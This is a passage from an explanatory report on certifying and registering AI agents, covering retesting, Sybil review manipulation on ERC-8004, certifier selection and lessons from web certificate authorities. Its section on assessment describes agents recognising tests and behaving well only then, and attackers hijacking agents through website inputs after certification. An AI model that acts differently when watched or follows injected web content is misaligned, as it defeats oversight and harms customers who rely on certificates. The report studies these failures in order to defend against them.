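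If the shopping company replaces the agent's model, the 300 tests no longer cover the agent in use. The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, so testing a few bookings isn't enough to restore the 1% bound. That requires 300 new tests with no failures, unless the assessor has good reason to think the update could affect only part of the agent's work.

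Changes that can void a Profile include a new model, a new type of work, a more consequential type of action and the removal of an important control. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a vendor releases a new model version and the bank suspends the agent's Profile the same day, pending a retest. An AIUC-1 certificate depends more on a schedule. Zeltser notes that it reflects only the annual audit, and suggests also asking for the latest quarterly test results.

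Expiry dates are useful even if the company changes nothing. An airline may redesign its website, or a tool on another server may begin to return different data. A one-month certificate will run out whether or not anyone at the shopping company notices these changes.

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a more gradual method. An agent's scores on tests of robustness would determine how much money it could handle, and any change to its weights or architecture would void its certification. Otherwise, its scores would decline with time:

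effective score = e^(−*λ*Δ*t*) × certified score

Δ*t* is the time since certification and *λ* sets the speed of the decline. For example, suppose that a score halves every 90 days and that an agent needs a score of 0.80 to buy tickets. An agent certified at 0.90 would fall below the threshold after about 15 days and have to retake the tests.

Baxi says that the decline starts slowly and then accelerates, but under this formula it starts quickly and then slows. In the example, the score falls by 0.19 in the first 30 days and by 0.15 in the next 30. The formula also lowers the score of an agent that hasn't changed. It is better understood as a way to make companies retest their agents than as an estimate of how quickly agents get worse.

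Baxi would add random audits. The chance of an audit is 1 − e^(−*μ*Δ*t*), where Δ*t* is now the time since the last audit, and *μ* is larger for agents with more authority. An agent that fails loses its level of authority immediately. Random timing makes it harder for a company to install a better model just before a test. This works only if the assessor gives no warning and tests the agent that customers use.

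### Agents that behave differently under assessment

An agent may recognise a test even if nobody announces it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. A shopping agent might notice that fares never change, or that the traveller's card number is one that developers use for testing. An agent that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse at other times, but test results are evidence about ordinary work only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An assessor who sees only the tests can't confirm that it does. Hsu and colleagues list this among their open research questions.

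An outsider can cause the same problem even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Singh considers an attacker who can interfere with an agent's inputs, for example by controlling a website the agent reads. The attacker does nothing until the agent is certified, so the assessor sees exactly what an agent free of interference would produce, and no test can distinguish the two. Singh compares this to the "defeat devices" in cars that met emissions limits only during tests.

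The harm depends on how long the agent works without inspection. If nobody can withdraw the certificate, the expected number of extra failures is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*),

where *H* is the number of uninspected tasks, *v* is the failure rate under attack, *p* is the normal failure rate, and 1 − *γ* is the chance that an agent free of interference earns the certificate. Suppose that an attack raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, and that 95% of such agents pass. The attacker could then expect to cause at least 380 extra failures in 10,000 bookings. A harder test wouldn't reduce that number unless it also failed more of the agents that nobody had attacked.

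Singh tried this on a simulated banking agent. Attacks that began after certification caused about two extra security violations in every four tasks. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so current agents might resist these attacks better. But the mathematical argument doesn't depend on the model, and it would also apply to one that could reliably recognise tests and behaved well only during them.

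Monitoring an agent after certification helps. In another of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently revoke the certificate cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitor worked. The agent also completed fewer tasks, because it had to stop once it lost its certificate. The airline should probably choose an agent whose certifier monitors its live bookings and can quickly withdraw the certificate over one that has only passed a harder exam.

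### Certifying a single action

A certifier wouldn't need to predict an agent's behaviour if the recipient could check each action before it took effect. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes accompanying an action with a proof that it satisfies an agreed rule.

1. The airline, or whoever sets the policy, writes the rule in formal logic.
2. A compiler turns the rule into equations.
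3. The agent's software produces a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies them.
4. The airline's software checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

The equations come from a simple translation in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)², which is zero only when the two are equal. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a rule requires that the passenger be number 8 and that the airline be number 17 or 23. With *n* for the passenger and *a* for the airline, it becomes

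(*n* − 8)² + (*a* − 17)²(*a* − 23)² = 0.

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both requirements hold. A price limit becomes a range check, which gives 0 if the price is within the limit and 1 if it isn't.

The airline wouldn't have to trust the agent or know how it works, and some of the data could stay private. A business traveller's agent could prove that a fare fits the employer's travel budget without revealing the budget. But the traveller's bank can check an ordinary 400-euro limit just by comparing two numbers. The proof is worth the trouble only when the recipient isn't allowed to see the data or can't easily repeat the check.

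Gabbay stresses that a valid proof doesn't show that the rule is wise, that the compiler is free of bugs or that the proof system is set up properly. The hijacked agent that bought a flight with two overnight stops could have proved that the flight was on the approved list and under the price limit. A rule against overnight stops would have prevented the purchase, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. The proof also can't establish that the agent supplied true data. Gabbay has worked out the logic but is still turning it into a practical cryptographic system.

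### The case for imperfect certificates

Defenders of certification can reply that without a certificate the airline would have only the shopping company's word. Even a modest test excludes bad agents. An agent that fails 5% of its bookings has about a one in five million chance of passing 300 independent tests. If a known attack works on an agent every time, a single attempt will expose the weakness. Sensiba says that AIUC updates its standard every quarter to reflect new research and real incidents, so an attack that worked on one company's agent can become a test for other companies' agents. Tests will still miss rare failures and new attacks, but agents often fail in common and familiar ways.

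A certificate also helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the shopping agent causes a loss, the airline can find out which version the assessor tested, which actions the tests covered and who signed the result. A company that had one version certified but ran another would find it hard to argue that the loss was an accident. An assessor who skipped an obvious test would also bear some responsibility.

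*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a recognised certificate helps insurers decide quickly which agents to cover, and that a lapse can give them grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens with security certificates in cyber insurance. This gives operators a reason to keep their certificates valid between audits. The paper also argues that certificates based on how an agent performs would be better.

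AIUC's supporters think insurance also keeps the tester honest. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with the company's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, the argument is that a tester whose work is tied to insurance has "skin in the game". A tester that had to pay for the failures of agents it passed would have a reason to be strict. How strong that reason is for AIUC depends on how much of each loss it would pay itself and how much the insurers behind its policies would pay.

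## How can a registry be gamed?

An operator can game a registry by inventing satisfied customers, buying the identity of an agent that has real ones, or looking for a certifier that passes almost anyone. The best evidence about invented customers comes from the ERC-8004 registries, which opened on Ethereum in January 2026. They run on public blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read and, for a small fee, write to. Researchers can therefore examine every registration and review.

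### Three registries that anyone can write to

Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard, according to RNWY's *ERC-8004*. Each agent's number in the identity registry is a token, so the owner can sell it like any other digital collectible.

The reputation registry stores reviews. Each review is a number with optional labels, such as "quality" or "response time", and may link to a file with more details. Whoever consults the registry chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the registry returns the average, so an agent has no official score.

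The third registry is for validation. Independent checkers would use it to record their results, for example after redoing an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which covers the period up to 13 May 2026, found no working copy of it on the main networks. Reviews were therefore the only evidence in the registries of how an agent behaved.

An early draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the agent to authorise each reviewer, which would have let it shut out unhappy customers, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The registries now in use accept reviews from any wallet (a blockchain account) except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, and allow scores as high as 10^38. Unhappy customers can now post reviews, but so can people who have never used the agent. Even the early draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. Other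 developers were expected to build services that would judge the reviewers.

### Most registrations are empty

The study covers 173,473 agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. The researchers downloaded each agent's registration file, which the agent's owner writes, and checked whether it followed the standard's format and listed a service.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
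|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review, in US cents | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

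In the paper's abstract, the researchers call the services in the second row live, but they counted every service an owner had declared, so the share that works may be even lower.

Many empty registrations are probably innocent. An owner may reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to other accounts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October. But the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are at work. One sentence, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", is shared by 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC.

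### Reviews for a third of a cent

An owner can't review an agent from the wallet that registered it, but can open a second wallet and review it from there. This costs only the network's transaction fee, and the reviewer doesn't have to show that they used the agent. On each network, more than 98% of reviews included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made a payment of the type used by x402, a protocol for small automatic payments.

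Averaging makes the attack easier. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, one more review of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. An agent with 20 reviews averaging 60 could reach 90 with a single review of 690. A rival can use the same formula to ruin a good agent. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. A limit of 0 to 100 would protect that agent, but not the typical one, which has so few reviews that a single score of 100 lifts it above 90.

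Honest reviews can also produce a meaningless average, because the standard sets no scale. On Ethereum, some people who use the label "review" give marks out of five and others out of 100. A 4 from one happy customer and an 86 from another give an average of 45. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were reports of revenue rather than ratings.

The researchers estimated what an attacker might gain by looking at agents on Base that had received traceable payments. The median agent had taken in 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a fake review. This comparison overstates the attacker's profit, since an attacker wouldn't capture all that income, and a higher score brings in money only if customers look at it. The study didn't test whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

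### How reliable is the Sybil count?

A new wallet needs a little currency to pay fees. The researchers found the wallet that first funded each reviewer, traced the money back to its original source, and grouped reviewers with the same source. They ignored sources that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), because unrelated people may use the same contract.

This method can flag honest wallets and miss dishonest ones. Strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may share a first funder, and the study doesn't mention excluding exchanges' wallets. A monitoring service that honestly checks agents from several wallets would also look like a Sybil group. A careful attacker, however, could escape notice by funding each wallet separately. The study gives no error rate, so its percentages are best read as rough estimates.

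The largest groups of wallets are hard to explain innocently, though. On BSC, one source funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about 74% of the network's reviews. Nearly three-quarters of those 20 wallets' reviews gave a score of 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten scores of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. Customers who merely used the same exchange wouldn't behave like this. Grouping wallets by funding source would miss the Base group, because a contract funded it.

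On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews that cited proof of payment and the same share of reviews with no evidence. But 669 reviews cited a code that leads to a real transfer, so either the fake reviewers were making real payments or the method flags many real customers. The payments don't show which, because all but one went into the same escrow account, which hides the agent that eventually received the money.

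On Ethereum, the suspect reviews went mainly to agents that somebody might hire. They affected 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a service, but only 4% of those whose file the researchers couldn't retrieve. Among affected agents that had services and other reviews, removing the suspect reviews would lower the median agent's score by about 16 points. On Base, flagged groups reviewed both working and empty agents, which looks more like automated bulk activity than an effort to promote particular agents.

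### Making reviews harder to fake

The researchers' recommendations for the standard address each weakness separately:

- Hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are active.
- Give every label a fixed scale.
- Replace the plain average with a median or something similar, and limit how much each reviewer can affect it.
- Ask for proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent, or at least mark reviews that lack it.
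- Make influence expensive, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- Include a default Sybil filter that limits the combined influence of wallets with the same funder.

They also advise against letting agents carry their reputations from one blockchain to another until each blockchain's own reviews are reliable. Otherwise, the blockchain that is easiest to manipulate would supply reputations to all the others.

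The researchers sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. In the current version, they accept that the standard deliberately leaves scales and scoring to other developers. Davide Crapis, one of the standard's authors, had made a similar argument before the study appeared. According to a paraphrase by RNWY, which offers its own trust service for agents, he said a review system needn't guarantee that every review is right, because a good product's average approaches the truth over time. RNWY objects that this works only if honest reviewers eventually outnumber dishonest ones. Honest reviewers were probably far from a majority on Base, where the researchers flagged about nine in ten reviewers.

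Several of the remedies are weaker than they look. An owner who has to show proof of payment can pay their own agent from another wallet and get the money back, less fees. CryptoSlate adds that if payment counts as credibility, big spenders will look trustworthy. Deposits also favor people with more money, since an honest customer with little may prefer not to review.

In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, the user veriscale suggested a gentler rule. A score would count as meaningful only if it came from more than ten different reviewers and the number of reviewers was over 30% of the number of reviews. Other scores would be labeled low-confidence, with no further penalty. This is fair to newcomers, who can't avoid having few reviews, but it doesn't stop Sybils, because eleven fake reviews on Base would cost about three cents.

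In 2002 the Microsoft researcher John Douceur showed that Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities, are always possible in a system with no trusted central authority (RNWY, *What Is an ERC-8004 Sybil Attack?*). A registry can therefore appoint an authority to verify reviewers' identities, or try to ensure that extra identities bring no advantage.

### Trust limits backed by payments

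AgentValve, a protocol designed by Zhang and colleagues, takes the second approach by replacing public scores with limits on how much money one agent will risk on another. Suppose the traveller's shopping agent trusts a fare-comparison service with 50 euros, and that service trusts an unknown ticket seller with 20. The shopping agent can then pay the seller up to 20 euros through this connection. The seller could create 10,000 agents that all vouch for it, but the limit would stay at 20 euros because no honest agent trusts the new ones with any money.

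The protocol reserves trust while a payment is open, so that several buyers can't all rely on the same 20 euros. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

| Feedback | Trust along the route | Buyer's direct trust in the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Rises by the amount paid |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | Becomes available again | Stays the same |
| Negative | Is lost permanently | Stays the same |

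At any moment, honest agents can lose no more to a group of cheats than the total trust they have extended to that group. This amount didn't change in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. When the researchers instead set payment limits by counting positive reviews, 10,000 identities could collect 10,000 times as much as one.

A dishonest buyer can also attack by paying for good service and then leaving negative feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. The damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid honest sellers. The multiple depends on how many steps a route may have.

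AgentValve is expensive for newcomers. A new seller has no trust links, so it pays a non-refundable fee for a link from one of a few agents that the system treats as trustworthy from the start. The fee equals the seller's starting limit, so a newcomer would have to pay 400 euros before it could sell a 400-euro ticket to a stranger straight away. This removes the profit from cheating the first customer and disappearing, but an honest seller pays the same fee. A newcomer could instead start with a small limit and earn more trust through small sales.

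Many legitimate payments also fail. The team built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments. The protocol allowed 41 when routes could have up to six steps and four branches, and 50 with up to ten steps and eight branches. Another 44 couldn't have gone through under any settings because the links were too small. In a simulated network with many more links, the two settings allowed 85% and 100% of payments. The protocol would therefore work best in a large, well-connected market, but a new market has to attract sellers before those connections exist.

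The guarantee also covers only the amount at risk at one time. A seller can behave well until buyers trust it with larger sums and then cheat them all. If a buyer doesn't notice a bad service before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. For a plane ticket bought months in advance, the deadline would have to fall after the flight.

### Why bad agents want certificates more

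A certifier can do harm even if nobody forges a review. In Edelman's study of TRUSTe's privacy seals, websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Lax checking was part of the problem. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

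But a certifier that carries out every test can produce the same result if bad agents are more likely to apply because they have more to gain from a certificate. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 agents are bad, that 20% of the good agents and 60% of the bad ones apply, and that the test passes 95% of good applicants and 40% of bad ones.

| | Good agents | Bad agents | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
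| All agents | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Applicants | 1,800 | 600 | 25% |
| Certified | 1,710 | 240 | 12.3% |
| Rejected | 90 | 360 | 80% |
| Never applied | 7,200 | 400 | 5.3% |

An airline that accepted only certified agents would get a higher share of bad ones than if it chose at random. The test itself isn't useless, since it cuts the share of bad agents among applicants by half. It just can't make up for the fact that bad agents are three times as likely to apply. In general, certified agents are worse than average whenever

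*a*(bad) × *p*(bad) > *a*(good) × *p*(good),

where *a* is the chance of applying and *p* is the chance of passing. Here the two sides are 0.24 and 0.19. For certified agents to be better than average, the test would have to pass fewer than 32% of bad applicants. The certifier could also try to attract more good ones, for example by lowering its price. If good agents applied as often as bad ones, only 4.5% of certified agents would be bad.

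The airline would learn more from a list of rejected agents, four-fifths of which are bad. Certifiers rarely have a reason to publish one, because applicants are their customers. Publishing it would also harm the 90 good agents that failed, and a bad agent on the list could register again under another name.

### Choosing the easiest certifier

These numbers assume that each agent gets one attempt. If rejected applicants could try a second and a third certifier, with the same chance of passing each time, nearly all the good applicants would pass, but so would about 470 of the 600 bad ones. Bad agents would then make up 20.7% of those certified. The result would be worse if some certifiers were more lenient, since bad applicants would try those first.

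Some designs encourage operators to choose lenient checkers. In January 2026, cybercentry proposed *ERC-8126*, a set of paid security checks that would give each agent one risk score from 0 to 100, and expected the companies doing the checks to compete on quality, speed and price. Ethereum's later draft of *ERC-8126* has five types of check and uses ERC-8004 identities. Competition should lower prices, but an operator who can pick the checker may prefer the one that finds the fewest problems. The early draft of ERC-8004 has the same flaw, because the agent's owner names the validator and no rule in the draft stops them from naming one they control.

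The usual remedy is to let somebody else, such as the customer or an insurer, choose the certifier, and to publish every attempt. An established company can take a strict test and survive one public failure, but a newcomer may have no other record, so an unlucky failure could drive away most of its early customers. Neither measure detects an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

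### Borrowed names and second-hand identities

An operator can also take advantage of a reputation that somebody else has earned, or escape from its own.

| Method | Remedy | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Use a name that resembles a trusted one | Check legal names and review similar ones before registration | Fees, delays and refusals for small companies whose names resemble a large one's |
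| Buy an identity with good reviews | Ban transfers, or restart the record after a sale | The buyer of a genuine business loses its record |
| Drop an identity with bad reviews and register again | Charge for entry, or give new agents low limits | Every newcomer pays for the behaviour of those who came back |

Look-alike names are easy to create on ERC-8004. The registry guarantees only that an agent's number is unique, so anyone can write an airline's name in the description. A registry that uses domain names prevents exact copies. But a fraudster could still imitate an agent at fares.example.com by registering fares-example.com, which many people would take for the same company. Software that compares the full address won't confuse the two, so the main risk is to people and to agents that choose by name.

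Resale is a problem because reviews belong to the token. Someone who buys a well-reviewed agent's token can attach it to different software and keep the reviews. RNWY offers a non-transferable identity that stays with the owner's wallet. However, a ban on transfers would have prevented Nookplot from handing out the identities it registered for others. It also wouldn't stop a determined seller, who could hand over the wallet's private key or sell the company that owns the wallet. Showing the date of each transfer and separating out reviews from before it would be less restrictive but would miss the same private sales.

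## What do the failures of web certificate authorities teach?

Many proposals for agent registries copy the web's certificate system, so its failures suggest what could go wrong with them. Browsers accept certificates from a list of certificate authorities (CAs). With few exceptions, any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, even if the domain's owner has never dealt with that CA.

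### DigiNotar: one CA could vouch for any website

In 2011 an intruder used a small Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, to impersonate Google. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the attack for the Dutch government.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's web servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
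| 19 July | A routine check reveals false certificates, and DigiNotar starts revoking those it can find |
| 4 August | Large-scale use of a false Google certificate begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran reports a warning from the Chrome browser |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, as do most browser makers that haven't already |
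| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The false certificate covered every web address ending in google.com. The attacker sent people who wanted Google to another machine, probably by planting false entries in DNS servers, and their browsers accepted the machine's certificate. The attacker could then probably read their email and capture their passwords. Requests to check the certificate's status came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of victims is only roughly known, because several people can share an IP address and some old browsers never checked.

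DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days when the Gmail user posted the warning. The company thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed the Google certificate. Chrome caught the certificate because it made extra checks on certificates for Google's own websites. Few other websites had this protection.

Nobody could establish how many false certificates existed. The investigators identified 531, but the intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's CAs and had tampered with their logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Honest customers therefore had to replace their certificates too. At first, DigiNotar's online status service also reported certificates as valid even when DigiNotar had no record of issuing them. From 1 September it approved only those on a list of known genuine certificates.

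An agent registry should likewise keep its logs on separate machines and reject any credential it has no record of issuing. It also matters which operators each registry can vouch for. If an airline accepts agents from 20 registries, and each can vouch for any operator, an intruder only has to break into the weakest. The airline could record which registry each operator uses and reject credentials for that operator from any other. Website owners can do something similar by listing in DNS the CAs they allow to issue their certificates. But the CA checks this list, which prevents honest mistakes and doesn't stop an intruder who controls a CA, so the airline would have to make the check itself.

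A false agent certificate would be easier to use than the false one DigiNotar issued for Google. A website only responds to visitors, so the attacker in Iran had to redirect people's traffic before using the certificate. An agent makes the first contact, so an impostor with a false certificate could send the airline a request straight away. A false certificate could do more harm to the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose. The law would recognise such a company's contracts and transfers only if they carried its digital certificate, so whoever obtained a false one might be able to give away the company's assets.

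### Certificate Transparency: making false certificates visible

Google had no way to know that DigiNotar's systems had issued a certificate in its name. After the attack, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs that no CA can alter without detection.

1. The CA submits each new certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate.
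3. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate that comes without these promises.
4. Domain owners, or companies they hire, watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

A log may hold billions of certificates, so it needs a quick way to prove that a particular one is there. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose that a log holds four certificates with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, and that H is the hash function. The log computes

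*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*R* = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

and signs *R*, the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, it supplies only *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The person checking hashes the certificate to get *h*₃, combines that with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄. If the result equals *R*, the certificate is in the log, because it is impractical to find a different certificate that leads to the same root. The proof grows very slowly. Doubling the number of certificates adds one hash, so a log of a billion needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

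The tree also lets people check that nobody has removed or changed an old entry. If four more certificates with combined hash *S* arrive, the new root is H(*R*, *S*). Anyone who kept the old root can ask for *S*, repeat the calculation and confirm that the first four certificates are still there unchanged. A dishonest log operator could show different trees to different people, so those who watch the logs also need to compare the roots they receive.

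In September 2015 this system exposed a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. SecurityWeek reports that it came from Thawte, a CA owned by the security company Symantec, and appeared in the logs because Chrome had started requiring logging for one class of certificate that January. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for existing domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

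The logs did better than Symantec's own first investigation, but they didn't stop the certificates from being issued. A log accepts any certificate signed by a recognised CA, without any check on whether the domain's owner wanted it, so the owner finds out only later, if someone is monitoring the log. Symantec had issued such test certificates since 2009, and most were of a class it didn't have to log. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016.

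GoDaddy's agent registry already has a transparency log, which could help an operator spot an agent that somebody else has registered in its name. A small operator might never check the log, so the registry should probably also send alerts. The log is much less useful for claims about conduct. Google could recognise a false google.com certificate immediately because it knew which ones it had requested. But if a certifier logs a claim that a shopping agent passed 300 booking tests, outsiders have no record of their own to check it against. The log can still show that the certifier made the claim, and when, so the certifier couldn't deny it later.

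### Symantec: three years from discovery to removal

On 19 January 2017, a post on a Mozilla mailing list reported more questionable Symantec certificates. Symantec had let four outside companies approve and issue certificates under its name, and nothing in a certificate showed which company had done the checking. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed faulty certificates from one of them, CrossCert in South Korea. Some contained domains that CrossCert had never checked. CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

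Symantec answered that it had relied on annual audits and that an auditor had let it down. But Mozilla found that the audits had obvious gaps. CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, so it didn't cover everything CrossCert could issue. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor. A third, Certisur, had no audit against the industry's basic rules for website certificates. Symantec also split its own 2016 audit into two periods. The second period got a mostly clean report, and Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the audit for this reason.

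Browser makers decided to remove Symantec in stages. Under Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and the rest, with a few exceptions, starting in October 2018. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the plan in phases. The process ended about three years after the google.com certificate was discovered and 21 months after the mailing list post.

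Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, but Symantec had far more customers, and removing it overnight would have made many honest websites unreachable. An agent registry could become just as hard to remove. If most shopping agents had certificates from one registry, an airline that stopped accepting them would lose sales, so it might put up with the registry's careless checks for years. Switching would be easier if operators could register with two registries from the start.

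Any registry that lets partners do its checks should name the partner in each record, so that people can reject one partner's work without rejecting everyone's. Drake's proposed registry does this by recording the registrar. CrossCert chose to pay for a narrower audit, much as a vendor seeking a compliance certificate might submit only some of its agents for testing. In both cases, the reader has to look up what the auditor covered.

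### Entrust: removal for a missing link

The case against Entrust, another large CA, began with a much less serious fault. Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome, alerted the company to it in early 2024. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, Entrust then found that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required web link to the CA's statement of its practices. The missing link probably didn't put any user at risk, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. By 1 May, Mozilla reports, it had revoked only 55% of them.

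Entrust had also deliberately kept issuing faulty certificates after learning of the problem. Mozilla told its community that the incidents had been "relatively minor initially" and that Entrust's response had made them much worse. It asked Entrust for a report by 7 June explaining, among other things, how the failures fitted with promises the company had made after similar incidents in 2020. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) concludes that Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from the old ones, which it had broken.

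Google had already announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox those issued after 30 November. Older certificates would keep working until they expired, so Entrust's existing customers did not have to replace them immediately.

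The browser makers reasoned that a CA that ignores deadlines for a harmless fault may also ignore them for a dangerous one, and that waiting for proof would mean waiting for another DigiNotar. Their decision is easier to defend because the evidence was public, though it may seem harsh to ruin a business over a missing link. CAs have to publish reports on their mistakes, so browser makers could compare what Entrust had promised in 2020 with what it did in 2024. Agent registries have no common duty to publish such reports, so an airline that wanted to know how often a registry had missed its own deadlines would usually have to ask the registry.

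Entrust also arranged to keep working after its removal by vetting applicants for another CA, SSL.com, which would check domains, issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes. Wilson supported this, and it is a sensible way to keep a company's skills while limiting its power. An agent registry should have rules on whether a certifier that has lost its recognition may work for another certifier.

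### Who would enforce the rules for agents?

Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft could discipline CAs because they make the browsers most people use. A certificate that those browsers reject is nearly useless to a public website. The four are the only browser makers recorded as voting in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the current schedule for certificate lifetimes. Under the forum's rules, a ballot needs approval from two-thirds of the CAs that vote and more than half of the browser makers. A browser maker can also act alone, as Google did when it announced its decision on Entrust a month before Mozilla.

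This discipline already works badly outside browsers. Ayer's *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* examines other software that relies on Mozilla's list of CAs, including common tools on Linux. Most of it used copies of the list in a format that could not record the date after which Firefox would reject new Entrust certificates. Most programs would therefore keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject the old ones too. AI agents often fetch data with software of this kind, so a shopping agent might trust a website that its user's browser would refuse.

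Ayer also points out that a dishonest CA could evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates. He would prefer browsers to reject any Entrust certificate that expires after 2 January 2026, by which date all the old ones would have expired. A CA gains nothing by lying about the expiry date, because an earlier date only shortens the certificate's life. An agent registry that needs to phase out a certifier could use the same rule.

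Agents' own credentials have no equivalent of the browser makers. Each airline, bank or website decides which registries to accept, and most have neither the staff to investigate a registry nor enough customers to put pressure on it. The closest substitutes are companies that make this decision for many others. Visa can refuse to recognise an agent across the merchants that use its scheme, and a company that filters traffic for thousands of websites could stop accepting a careless registry's signatures. Such companies could enforce rules well, but they would also gain considerable power over which agents can do business, and they have less reason than browser makers to publish their evidence.

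### Extended validation: a true name that misled

An ordinary certificate names only a domain. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the CA also checks that a company legally exists. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address to help people tell a real bank from an imitation.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the company name in an EV certificate could mislead users. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll legally incorporated a second company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky for about $100 and got it an EV certificate for $77. Safari displayed the company's name in place of the web address, so his page looked much like the real Stripe's. The CA had made no mistake, since the company existed and Carroll owned it.

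People rarely looked at the company name in the address bar. In 2017, when Google proposed to hide it for Symantec's certificates, the SANS Internet Storm Center guessed that most users would ignore or not notice the change. *The Web's Identity Crisis*, published two years later by Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google, describes a large field experiment that removed the name for some Chrome users. Most measures of behaviour didn't change. In separate surveys, the researchers tried 14 variations on how browsers display company names and web addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of whose login page they were viewing. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar in late 2019.

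The field experiment measured ordinary browsing, so it can't rule out that the company's name sometimes helped a careful person avoid a fake site. But an attacker only needs to fool people who don't notice when the name is missing, and the name doesn't protect those people.

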